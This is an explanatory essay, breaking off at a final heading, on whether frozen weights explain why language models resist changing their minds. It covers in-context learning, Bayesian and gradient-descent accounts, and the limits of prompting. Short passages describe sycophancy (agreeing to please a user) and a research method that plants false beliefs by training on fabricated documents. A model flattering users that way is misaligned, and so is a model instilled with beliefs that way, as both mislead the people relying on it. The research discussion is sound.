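# Does the end of training explain why AI models fail to change their minds in conversation?

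## What is frozen when a model is released, and what is that supposed to explain?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many users have been frustrated by a model that gets something wrong, is shown evidence, and then repeats its original answer, or concedes the point but returns to its original answer a few messages later. One explanation is that developers train a model for months, release it, and then leave the numbers inside it unchanged. If those numbers hold the model's opinions, a user can't change its opinions by arguing with it.

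Part of this explanation is engineering fact. The rest depends on what a "belief" could be in an AI model, and on how long a change must last to count as a change of mind.

### From training to release

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number attached to it, called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds them up, puts the sum through a simple function and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The wiring and the weights together determine how the network turns an input into an output.

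During training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the preceding text. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After "To be or not to", a trained network should put most of its probability on "be". Repeating this process over trillions of words is called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

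Pre-training produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model reasons and responds to users. Developers show the network example answers to sample questions, then reward it for replies that human raters prefer and for solving mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. All of this changes the weights too. If a model tends to hold its position or give in when users object, post-training is an obvious place to look for the cause.

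In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees customers that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot. The company does not update the weights behind an existing name, and it releases improved versions under new names. The systems around the model, such as safety filters and the software that picks among likely tokens, can still change. Anthropic warns that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly, so a model may answer differently from one month to the next even if its weights are the same.

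A product name can refer to different models over time. In October 2026 OpenAI put a new model behind "chat-latest", a name that points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and told developers to expect regular replacements. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that providers make such updates centrally every few weeks or months, not after each exchange with a user. Someone who uses the same chatbot in spring and in autumn may well be using two different sets of weights, but the weights normally do not change within a conversation. A frozen model, in this sense, is one whose conversations do not change its weights. A weight update is any change that further training makes to the weights, before or after release.

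Freezing is easy to confuse with the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The released snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, about eight months after that January cutoff. A model is ignorant of recent events because of what was in its training data, and it could be just as ignorant of them if nobody had frozen it afterwards.

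### What happens during an answer

When a user types a question, the software splits it into tokens and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network refines these lists with a mechanism called attention, which adds information from other relevant tokens to each token's numbers. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

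The numbers the network computes on the way to its output are its activations. They are temporary and depend on both the weights and the text, so the same weights produce different activations for a question about tax law than for a request for a sonnet.

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the programmer's software sends the first two lines along with the third so that the third makes sense. The model "remembers" what a user said earlier because it reads the conversation again on every turn. This happens whether the programmer assembles the history or OpenAI's servers do, and OpenAI bills for the old tokens each time.

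A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next word. Besides the conversation, this can include a developer's instructions, search results, uploaded documents and the model's own written reasoning. The maximum size of the context is called the context window, which was 128,000 tokens for one 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the text exceeds that limit, some of it has to be removed.

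Researchers call it in-context learning when material in the context changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Part of the dispute is whether this should be called learning.

### What a model's belief could be

Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective. They argue that this standard doesn't apply to a network that has only learned to match its training text, because a false internal state isn't defective if it helps predict the text. Post-training that rewards truthful answers could supply the standard, so the chatbots people actually use "might well have beliefs". Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument leaves a lot open, since human raters reward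 what they take to be true.

For testing whether beliefs change, it helps to have something measurable. The simplest candidate is a stated belief: what a model says is true, or the probability it gives, when someone asks. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure that goes one step behind the words. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might say yes, and call the sum A. Do the same for all the ways of saying no, and call it D. The strength of the model's belief in p is then

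A / (A + D).

If a model assigns 60% probability to yes-like answers, 20% to no-like answers and 20% to evasions, its credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Leaving out the evasions keeps them from counting as doubt. This method can't detect lying, as its inventors admit, because it measures only the belief that the model's answers express.

Every probability in that formula is conditional on the text before the answer, and Hofweber and colleagues include only the question there. With twenty pages of evidence before the question, the same weights can in principle give a different probability. Whether they do, and by how much, has to be tested by experiment.

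A belief might also be a pattern in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number could account for many different responses. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they put 16 separate questions to a model. Three asked how likely something was, in different formats, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. They then supposed that each case had a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a yes decision rose with it:

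logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β above zero.

(The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The constants α and β capture how high the bar for a yes is and how sharply behaviour changes around it.) For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer z from some answers and use it to rank the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, the reply to a single request for a probability had more than 90% of that predictive power, but in weak models it had much less.

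That partly answers the worry in Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that, even if models have degrees of confidence, the usual experiments may fail to track them. Smolin and Wilder show that strong models' stated probabilities are consistent with their choices, at least in one-shot decisions. They also concede that a sceptic could accept every number and still refuse to call z a belief. That objection matters less for the question of stubbornness, because a user who complains that a model won't change its mind is complaining about what it says and does.

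Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far a belief should move. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a report that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true. The odds become even, so the model should now give the claim a 50% chance. Moving only to 30% would be under-revision, a smaller change than the evidence warrants, which users notice as "stubbornness". Moving to 80% would be over-revision, a larger change than the evidence warrants.

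Real conversations are more complicated than this, because users express wishes as well as present evidence. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user because the user wants it, not because of evidence. From the outside, it can look just like open-mindedness. The evidence may also contradict what the model learned in training, as when an attached news story names a new prime minister but the training data repeatedly names the old one. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

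Suppose a user shows a model on Monday that a bridge has closed, and the model plans routes around it for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation, and the model plans a route over the bridge. The model changed its mind on Monday, but the change didn't carry over to the new conversation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that solves a hard request one day and starts from zero when it gets the same request the next. Both criticisms concern what is lost between conversations, not whether a model can change its mind within one.

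Engineers have several ways to help a released model retain new information. A memory store keeps notes or records outside the model and puts them back into its context later, so the weights can stay frozen. Test-time training updates some of the model's weights while it is in use. Continual learning is the broader goal of gaining knowledge or skill from a stream of experience while keeping what was learned before.

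### Sutton's case against frozen models

The best-known advocate of that goal is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial, error and reward. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025, he argued that language models learn from the wrong thing, because they learn what a person said in a given situation rather than acting and learning from the result.

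Patel objected that a model can predict what happens next in a conversation, because it can say how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said it still had no prediction "in the substantive sense", since models "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". To learn from the surprise, he said, they would have to adjust.

Sutton is right that ordinary released models lack a step that happens in training. When a model in training predicts the next token wrongly, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights. When a user sends a surprising reply after release, nothing measures how surprising it was or corrects the network for having expected something else.

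Patel replied that the capability exists in context. A model working on a mathematics problem, he said, will write out one approach, identify it as the wrong way to think about the problem, and start again with another. He asked whether Sutton meant something else or only wanted this flexibility to extend over longer periods. Sutton repeated that the models make no changes based on what happens. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token and updating on the surprise was exactly what Sutton was asking for, Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, what it should say, and not the world's response.

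Both of them had a point, and they were partly talking about different things. Patel's example shows that text already in the context can redirect what a model does next, which is hard to reconcile with "no changes" taken literally. But the text in his example is the model's own reasoning, and seeing a model abandon a proof strategy doesn't show whether it will give up a settled view of the world when a stranger gives it contrary evidence.

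Sutton was more specific later in the interview, when Patel described a new employee who absorbs context about clients and the company. Sutton said that with language models all such information has to go into the context window, whereas in a continual learning system "it just goes into the weights". So he does not deny that a language model can take in the information, but he objects that it stays in the context window instead of changing the weights.

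Sutton was blunter in 2026, in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. By then he had a commercial interest in the claim as well as a scientific one, because he and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. When the host Sonya Huang said that chatbots form memories about her and do some in-context learning, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." She asked whether it would be enough if a small number of weights changed. He answered that making a language model in the first place had involved forming many new concepts through weight learning, and he wanted that process to continue instead of happening once.

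Javed said that more context changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned to use a changed state in making its next prediction. He would not call that learning. But when Huang suggested that shared skills might be in the weights and personal details in the context, Javed accepted that knowledge could be in both, as long as the weights could also change. He compared this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk. Over two or three years, he said, they learn to walk again by watching their feet, because the brain can overwrite something that had been true for 20 years.

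Javed's version and Patel's differ very little on the facts. Javed and Patel both accept that context alters what a model predicts, but they disagree about whether to call that learning and how much it can achieve. Sutton and Javed are also discussing whether machines can acquire deep new skills, which is a bigger question than whether a chatbot will admit it got a date wrong.

### The argument, step by step

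Sutton's complaint is about learning, and he does not lay out the extra steps needed to turn it into an explanation of stubbornness. The full argument is as follows.

1. A model's weights stop changing at release. (Engineering fact, with exceptions.)
2. A model's weights hold its beliefs. (Contested.)
3. Only a weight update changes a belief. (Contested, because of the word "only".)
4. So conversation cannot change a model's beliefs. (Follows if the steps above are true.)
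5. That is why models seem stubborn. (Contested, even if conversation really cannot change beliefs.)

The claim about release has small exceptions. On the Sequoia podcast, Javed gave the example of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from its users. Cursor pools data from many people for each update, so no single user can teach the model anything in particular. For nearly everyone who argues with a chatbot, the weights don't change during the conversation.

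The weights hold a great deal of knowledge, which is why a model can answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France in an empty conversation. But the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing people converse with is best understood as a virtual entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory, and that this entity has what he calls quasi-beliefs. If he is right, the beliefs that matter in an argument belong to the thread rather than to the abstract model underneath.

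Smolin and Wilder tested this experimentally. They had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek 3.2, reason in writing about the same case five times. The reasoning differed from run to run because each token is chosen partly by chance. After each of the five passages, they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers for a given case was due to which passage the model had just written, even though the weights and the case were identical. But responses that followed one passage usually still helped to predict responses that followed another. The weights seem to give separate conversations a common starting point, from which they then diverge.

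There is evidence from inside the network as well. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in and recorded its activations. They fitted a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the activations alone. To stop it from merely learning which answer the model was about to give, they included cases in which a user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Then they replayed whole conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious and one in which it ended up describing itself as a god. For each set of questions they computed a margin,

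Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)],

which is positive when the activations sort truth from falsehood correctly. On general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, it held roughly steady. On questions about the subject of the conversation it turned negative: the pattern that had marked true answers now marked false ones.

The model's temporary activity changed a lot in these cases, while its weights stayed the same. How to interpret this is less clear. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests to it, and a science fiction story plainly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. If so, the change in activity may not be a change in belief. A model that drifts into claiming to be a god also does little to show that changing one's mind is good. Still, anyone who says that the weights fix what a model represents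 as true has to explain why the activity changed so much.

Weight updates can change a model's beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a way to do this deliberately, in which researchers write documents that treat a false claim as fact and then train a model further on them. In the paper's tests, it mattered most that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, and the apparent credibility of the source mattered much less. A weight update can therefore instil a belief without anything that resembles weighing evidence, which gives reason to doubt that more updates would make models more reasonable.

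The probability that a model gives to a claim is some function f(W, C) of its weights W and the context C. Freezing the model holds W constant, but C grows with every message. Inferring a constant belief from constant weights therefore requires a further assumption, that f hardly responds to C. This is the weak point of the argument, because no fact about release dates establishes that assumption.

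A defender of this explanation could define a model's real belief as what it would say in a fresh conversation with nothing else in the context. Talking to a frozen model then never changes its beliefs, more or less by definition. This explains why the model forgets Monday's conversation by Tuesday, but not why it wouldn't change its mind during Monday's conversation, which is what the user with the bridge was complaining about.

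### Four predictions

The stronger reading, that freezing makes models stick to their views within a conversation, has at least four testable consequences.

1. Context should barely move beliefs. If someone asks a model for a probability, supplies evidence and asks again in the same conversation, the two numbers should lie close together however strong the evidence is. A fair test needs a comparison in which the user merely insists, because a model that yields equally to proof and to nagging may be showing sycophancy.

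2. Beliefs that a model forms after release should not be sticky for this reason. Suppose a model reads an unfamiliar program and decides, halfway through a conversation, that the bug is in the login code. That conclusion was never in the weights, so frozen weights cannot be what protects it. If the model defends it against contrary evidence all the same, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the earlier text that it keeps rereading or in habits from post-training.

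3. A change in training, followed by freezing, should not cure stubbornness. A developer could train a model to revise its views better and then release it with weights every bit as fixed as before. If fixed weights are the cause, the trouble should remain. The test has to use claims that the extra training did not touch. Otherwise the developer may only have replaced one set of opinions with another.

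4. Weight updates should cure it. Models that go on learning during use should revise their beliefs about as much as the evidence warrants, and visibly better than frozen models given the same evidence in their context. Movement alone would not be enough. A model that swings to 80% on evidence that supports 50%, or that learns about the closed bridge and loses track of the open ones, has swapped one fault for another.

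## How can a model learn from a conversation if its weights do not change?

During a conversation with a frozen model, only the text changes, so the model can learn from a user only through the computations that let one passage affect how the network processes another. Researchers know exactly what those computations are, because people designed them, but disagree about what a trained model uses them for and how much they could ever achieve.

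### How earlier text affects later text

Suppose a user writes "The Mill Road bridge is closed" and, some messages later, asks "Should I drive over the bridge?" An attention layer multiplies each token's vector (its list of numbers) by three of its matrices, which are fixed grids of weights. The results are the token's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself. The layer then takes three steps.

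1. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A large total means a close match.
2. A function called softmax turns these totals into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The layer averages the tokens' values in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth fixed matrix, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

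Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write this in one line. For a layer that makes a single set of comparisons, it is

e ← e + P V softmax(Kᵀq),

where e is the token's vector and q is its query, the columns of K and V are the keys and values, and P is the fourth matrix.

Suppose that for the second "bridge", the match with "closed" scores 2 and two other tokens score 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. "Closed" therefore gets 79% of the attention. If the user had written "open" instead, the same matrices would have produced a different key and value, and the layer would have output a different vector for the second "bridge". A feedforward network, made of ordinary layers with fixed weights, then processes that vector. Networks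 of this design, called transformers, repeat these two steps many times.

Attention is unusual because it multiplies vectors computed from the text by one another. Without the softmax, the context's contribution to the current token would be (Σ vkᵀ)q, where q is the current token's query and the sum runs over the keys k and values v of the tokens in the context. The matrix in brackets multiplies the query as a weight matrix would, but it is computed from the conversation and lasts only as long as the conversation does. Von Oswald and colleagues trace this idea to "fast weights", which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1992.

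In chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a user corrects something in the tenth message, the network does not reprocess the ninth in light of the correction. Later tokens can draw on the keys and values of both the old claim and the new one.

### Fixed weights can encode a way of learning

The idea that a network could learn with fixed weights is older than language models. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, can approximate the learning algorithms that normally adjust weights. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without changing its connections. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, compared the looping signals to short-term memory and ordinary weights to long-term memory.

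*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) uses a single connection to explain how a network can learn without changing its weights. Normally, a learning rule computes the connection's new weight from its input, its output, the error and the old weight. Because that rule is a function, a small extra network can compute it. The current value of the weight circulates as a signal in a loop, and the connection is replaced by a unit that multiplies its input by that signal. Learning then changes the signal, while the remaining weights are fixed and encode the learning rule.

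Building such a network by hand is hard work, so Younger and colleagues used ordinary training to find one. They used the 16 possible functions, such as AND and OR, that take two true-or-false inputs and give one true-or-false output. They gave the network 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, for 100 rounds. At each step it received two inputs and the correct answer to the previous step. Of the designs they tried, only the LSTM, a recurrent network with special memory cells, fully succeeded.

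After training, the LSTM needed about ten examples to learn a new function. Its error jumped whenever the function switched and then fell quickly, although its weights no longer changed. Younger and colleagues found that four memory cells stored a binary code for which of the 16 functions was in use. Larger versions learned quadratic functions, which have six unknown coefficients, from about 35 examples.

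The network acted as if the function were AND, then changed its behavior when it met evidence of a different function, all with its weights fixed. This is a simple form of belief revision, so the claim that only a weight update changes a belief is false as a general statement about neural networks. But this network's training had repeatedly rewarded it for noticing changes, whereas developers do not train chatbots by contradicting them every 256 words. The answer also always lay within a small family of functions.

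### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose a reason why a network trained on ordinary text would learn from its context. The parts of a document are related. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well during pre-training, a model has to work out what sort of document it is in. It can use the same skill later, when a user writes "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave its highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

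Xie and colleagues call the hidden thing that the model infers a concept. The prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

Every example changes the second factor. After n examples, the probability of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks roughly as exp(−rn), where r depends on how much worse the wrong concept predicts the examples. A model might never have seen a document that lists unrelated people's nationalities. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example carries enough information to outweigh the list's difference from the training documents. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts and found that in-context learning depended on that hidden structure.

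Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a more general reason to expect this. If training draws on many different tasks and penalises a network for every surprising token, the best possible network is one that infers the current task by Bayes' rule. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on flips of simulated coins, each with its own unknown bias. For such coins the ideal prediction after h heads in n flips is

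(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Before any flips, this rule gives heads a 50% chance. After eight heads in ten flips, it gives 9/12, or 75%. A network that has learned the rule updates its forecast after every flip without changing its weights.

Real language models are messier than coin predictors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian account on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They filled its context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", answered in the manner of a personality the model normally avoids, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Then they measured the probability that it would answer a new question in character. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds is

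log odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting point, N is the number of examples and γ sets how much they count. An ideal Bayesian would count each example in full, which means α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues used a positive α, so each example adds less than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is one half. With no examples, the model answers in character about 2% of the time. Four examples raise this to 12%, 16 raise it to 50%, and 36 raise it to 88%. Whether a user finds the model stubborn or easily swayed could therefore depend on how many examples they give it. Lowering the starting point, b, to −8 would raise the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 64.

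Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. The formula also predicted the tipping point, where the new personality becomes more likely than the old one. They could move that point by adding a vector to the model's activations, which acted like a change in b. They found something similar in a financial news task where they swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so that the model had to learn the new meanings from examples.

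Post-training can therefore make a behaviour so improbable that a few examples have little effect, though enough examples can still bring it back. Bigelow and colleagues studied only small models and two alternatives at a time, and their formula fits average behaviour better than single answers. Their task also differs from an argument about facts, because a hundred answers from a nihilist are good evidence that the next answer will be nihilistic, but not that nihilism is true.

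Models also depart from Bayes' rule in ways that matter for conversation. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had models play Twenty Questions, where one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, often proposed candidates that contradicted answers it had already received. It also became too confident in a few possibilities, and both faults grew worse as the game went on. Its probabilities were inconsistent too. The probability that the hidden person is Elvis Presley and that the answer to "Is this person European?" is no should be the same whichever part one asks about first, but with language models it generally changes with the order.

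Choudhury and colleagues raised the model's success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average without changing its weights. Their software asked the model for a varied set of candidates, had it check each one against every earlier answer, and discarded those that failed. It then picked the question that should narrow down the remaining candidates most. Better questions account for some of the gain, so it doesn't measure the effect of the checking alone. But the model could evidently recognise a contradiction when the software asked about it directly, even though it had failed to take the same answers into account when proposing candidates. It could therefore use the information in those answers without any change to its weights.

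### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another account compares in-context learning with gradient descent, the training method that makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer without the softmax can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context.

An attention layer can make the same prediction that a step of training would give, without changing any weights. In a simple case, the task is to learn a rule y = wx from one example, x = 2, y = 6, starting from w = 0. A step of gradient descent adds η(y − wx)x to w, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = ¼, the step adds ¼ × 6 × 2, so w becomes 3 and the prediction for a new input of 3 is 9. An attention layer can instead use the example's input as its key (2), the example's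 error as its value (6) and the new input as its query (3). It multiplies the three to get 36, and a fixed factor of ¼ reduces this to 9, the same prediction.

With N examples, both routes change the prediction for a new input x by

(η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x).

The construction only shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single attention layers on thousands of random problems of this kind, typically with ten examples and ten numbers per input. The trained layers matched the construction almost perfectly, and networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected their results to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

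Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that language models learn from context this way. Von Oswald's networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model trains on general text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. The construction also needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and one of its matrices depends on how many examples the user will supply. The matrices in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, have far fewer values near zero. In GPT-J, another open model, the ability to learn from context stayed about the same late in training while the weights kept changing, so that ability cannot depend on one particular setting of the weights.

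Shen and colleagues' best evidence concerns order. A gradient descent step that averages over all the examples gives the same result whatever order they come in. LLaMA-7B's answers changed when the same eight examples arrived in a different order. This is awkward for a strict Bayesian account too, because independent pieces of evidence should have the same combined force in any order. (Xie and colleagues' small networks were also sensitive to order, although they had learned from data designed to produce Bayesian inference.)

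The 2023 paper *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues that even for regression, transformers learn a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, so it needs fewer steps. Nobody has settled which algorithm large language models approximate, or whether they use just one. Under all these accounts, a fixed network can extract a pattern from its context and apply it to a new case.

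### The implicit weight update

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) avoid the dispute over algorithms by asking a narrower question. If some text in the context changes a model's output, could a change to the weights have produced the same output without that text?

Take the first layer of the feedforward network that follows attention, and call its weight matrix W. For one particular token, let a be the vector that reaches this layer when the text is missing. When the text is present, attention adds something to the vector, and a + d arrives instead. The layer computes W(a + d). The aim is to find an update U such that a layer with weights W + U gives the same result from a alone:

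(W + U)a = W(a + d).

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ua = Wd. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

U = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|².

Multiplying U by a gives Wd, as required, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. U is small because it has no effect on any vector at right angles to a.

For example, let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), which keeps the first entry of a vector and doubles the second. Let a = (1, 1) and d = (0, 1).

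- With the text, the layer receives (1, 2) and gives (1, 4).
- Without the text, the unchanged layer receives (1, 1) and gives (1, 2).
- For the update, Wd = (0, 2) and |a|² = 2, so U has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).
- Then W + U has rows (1, 0) and (1, 3). Applied to (1, 1), it gives (1, 4).

The text and the weight update lead to the same output. Dherin and colleagues extend the formula to a full stack of layers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the two outputs differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position in the text and to more realistic layers, and checks the result on small regression tasks.

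Whenever context changes a model's answer, some change to the weights would have had the same effect on that answer. Someone who accepts the weight change as a change of belief needs a reason to reject the change made by context. The size of the effect cannot be that reason, since it is the same in both cases. This weakens the case that models with frozen weights can't change their minds.

Learning from a conversation could differ from training in how long it lasts. If the text leaves the context, d becomes zero, and so does the update U. Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the hardware never computes it, and they stress that the equivalence is purely mathematical.

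The update also differs from one token to the next. Suppose another token arrives at the same layer with a = (1, 0), and the text again adds d = (0, 1). The correct output is now (1, 2), but the W + U calculated above gives (1, 1). This token needs its own update, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). A conversation is therefore not equivalent to a single retrained model. Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with one fixed update, fitted to up to 100 different queries, but only in a one-layer network doing regression.

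The formula also does not make the change reasonable. It holds for any text, including flattery and gibberish, and for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. Dherin and colleagues also show that the updates from successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because any series of updates can take that form if one is free to choose the error being reduced. Their comparison with real training is more informative. When they trained a copy of the network on the same examples, its error fell in much the same way, and the real and implicit updates pointed in similar directions. This is evidence of useful learning in one kind of regression problem, but it is little help in judging whether a chatbot believes a news report as strongly as it should.

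Turning information in the context into a lasting change in the weights is harder than the formula might suggest. The 2025 paper *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* describes an attempt to train models so that a later weight update would have the same effect as putting new information in the context. The method closed only part of the gap. A fact in the context can be more useful to a model than the same fact in its weights, as long as the fact stays in the context.

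### What context cannot do

If a learner that follows Bayes' rule starts by giving a claim zero odds, no evidence can raise them, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the model acquired the right concept in pre-training, so it does not cover cases where the concept is missing.

A model that gives a claim a very small probability can still be persuaded, though slowly. Suppose it gives the claim one chance in a million, then reads ten independent reports, each four times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Together, the reports multiply the odds by 4^10, or 1,048,576, which makes the claim slightly more likely than not. If the evidence accumulated as slowly as in the made-up Bigelow example, with α at one half, the model would need about 100 reports.

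Genewein and colleagues looked for tasks that are out of reach of any prompt. They began with a network trained on coins of every possible bias and wanted it to predict a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. That should be possible in principle, because a long enough run of suitable flips would convince the network that it had such a coin. In practice, the best run of six flips fell short. Six invented vectors that matched no real flip worked perfectly. (Researchers call this a soft prompt, and it needs direct access to the network's inputs, which an ordinary user of a chatbot doesn't have.)

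No prompt worked for their second target, a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. After six heads in ten flips, someone who knew those were the only options would give the next head a 76% chance, because the 80% coin is far more likely to have produced those flips. The original network would give it 7/12, or 58%. More flips can only narrow the network's estimate of the bias to around one value, not restrict it to two possible values. Soft prompts of six and even 25 vectors also failed. Retraining all the weights worked, as did LoRA, which adds a small trainable update to a network's matrices.

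Only a change to the weights is enough in this case, but the result doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because the coin network could take in only heads and tails, while a user can tell a chatbot that there are two coins and what their biases are. Genewein and colleagues identify another limit that may matter more for large models, which is that a task may call for behaviour unlike anything in training. They cite Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), who found that prompts and similar methods could bring out skills a model already had but could not teach it new ones. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a model trained on much of the internet.

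The softmax formula suggests one reason for such a limit. In the first layer, new text reduces the attention on every old token by the same proportion. If a word gave 60% of its attention to one neighbour and 30% to another, and new text takes half the total, the neighbours are left with 30% and 15%, which is still a ratio of two to one. Changing the weights could alter that ratio directly, whereas new text can alter it only in later layers, after changing the vectors those layers compare. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, a 2023 paper, proves a related result for a network with one attention layer. If the weights stay fixed, no tuned prompt can make the network reproduce certain pairs of examples that share a token.

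Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied whether one prompt of ordinary text, placed before every question in a set, can get a fixed transformer to give all the required answers. They proved that no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of reasonable length. Counting shows why some such limit must exist. There are 1,024 different prompts of ten binary symbols but more than a million ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, so most sets of answers have no prompt that produces them.

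Yu and colleagues found that a prompt much shorter than the task probably won't help, while one much longer can outweigh the question, so that the transformer gives the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. These results are about transformers in general, with only small experiments to support them, and they don't show that a long conversation will stop a user's messages from affecting a commercial chatbot's answers.

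None of this rules out changing one belief. A single yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, and counting gives no reason why a prompt couldn't produce either one. Finding that prompt may be hard, however. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. So when a user fails to persuade a model, there may still be some text that would have worked. That text might not be a good argument, because any string of words that triggers the right answer would count.

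### New facts and new ways of thinking

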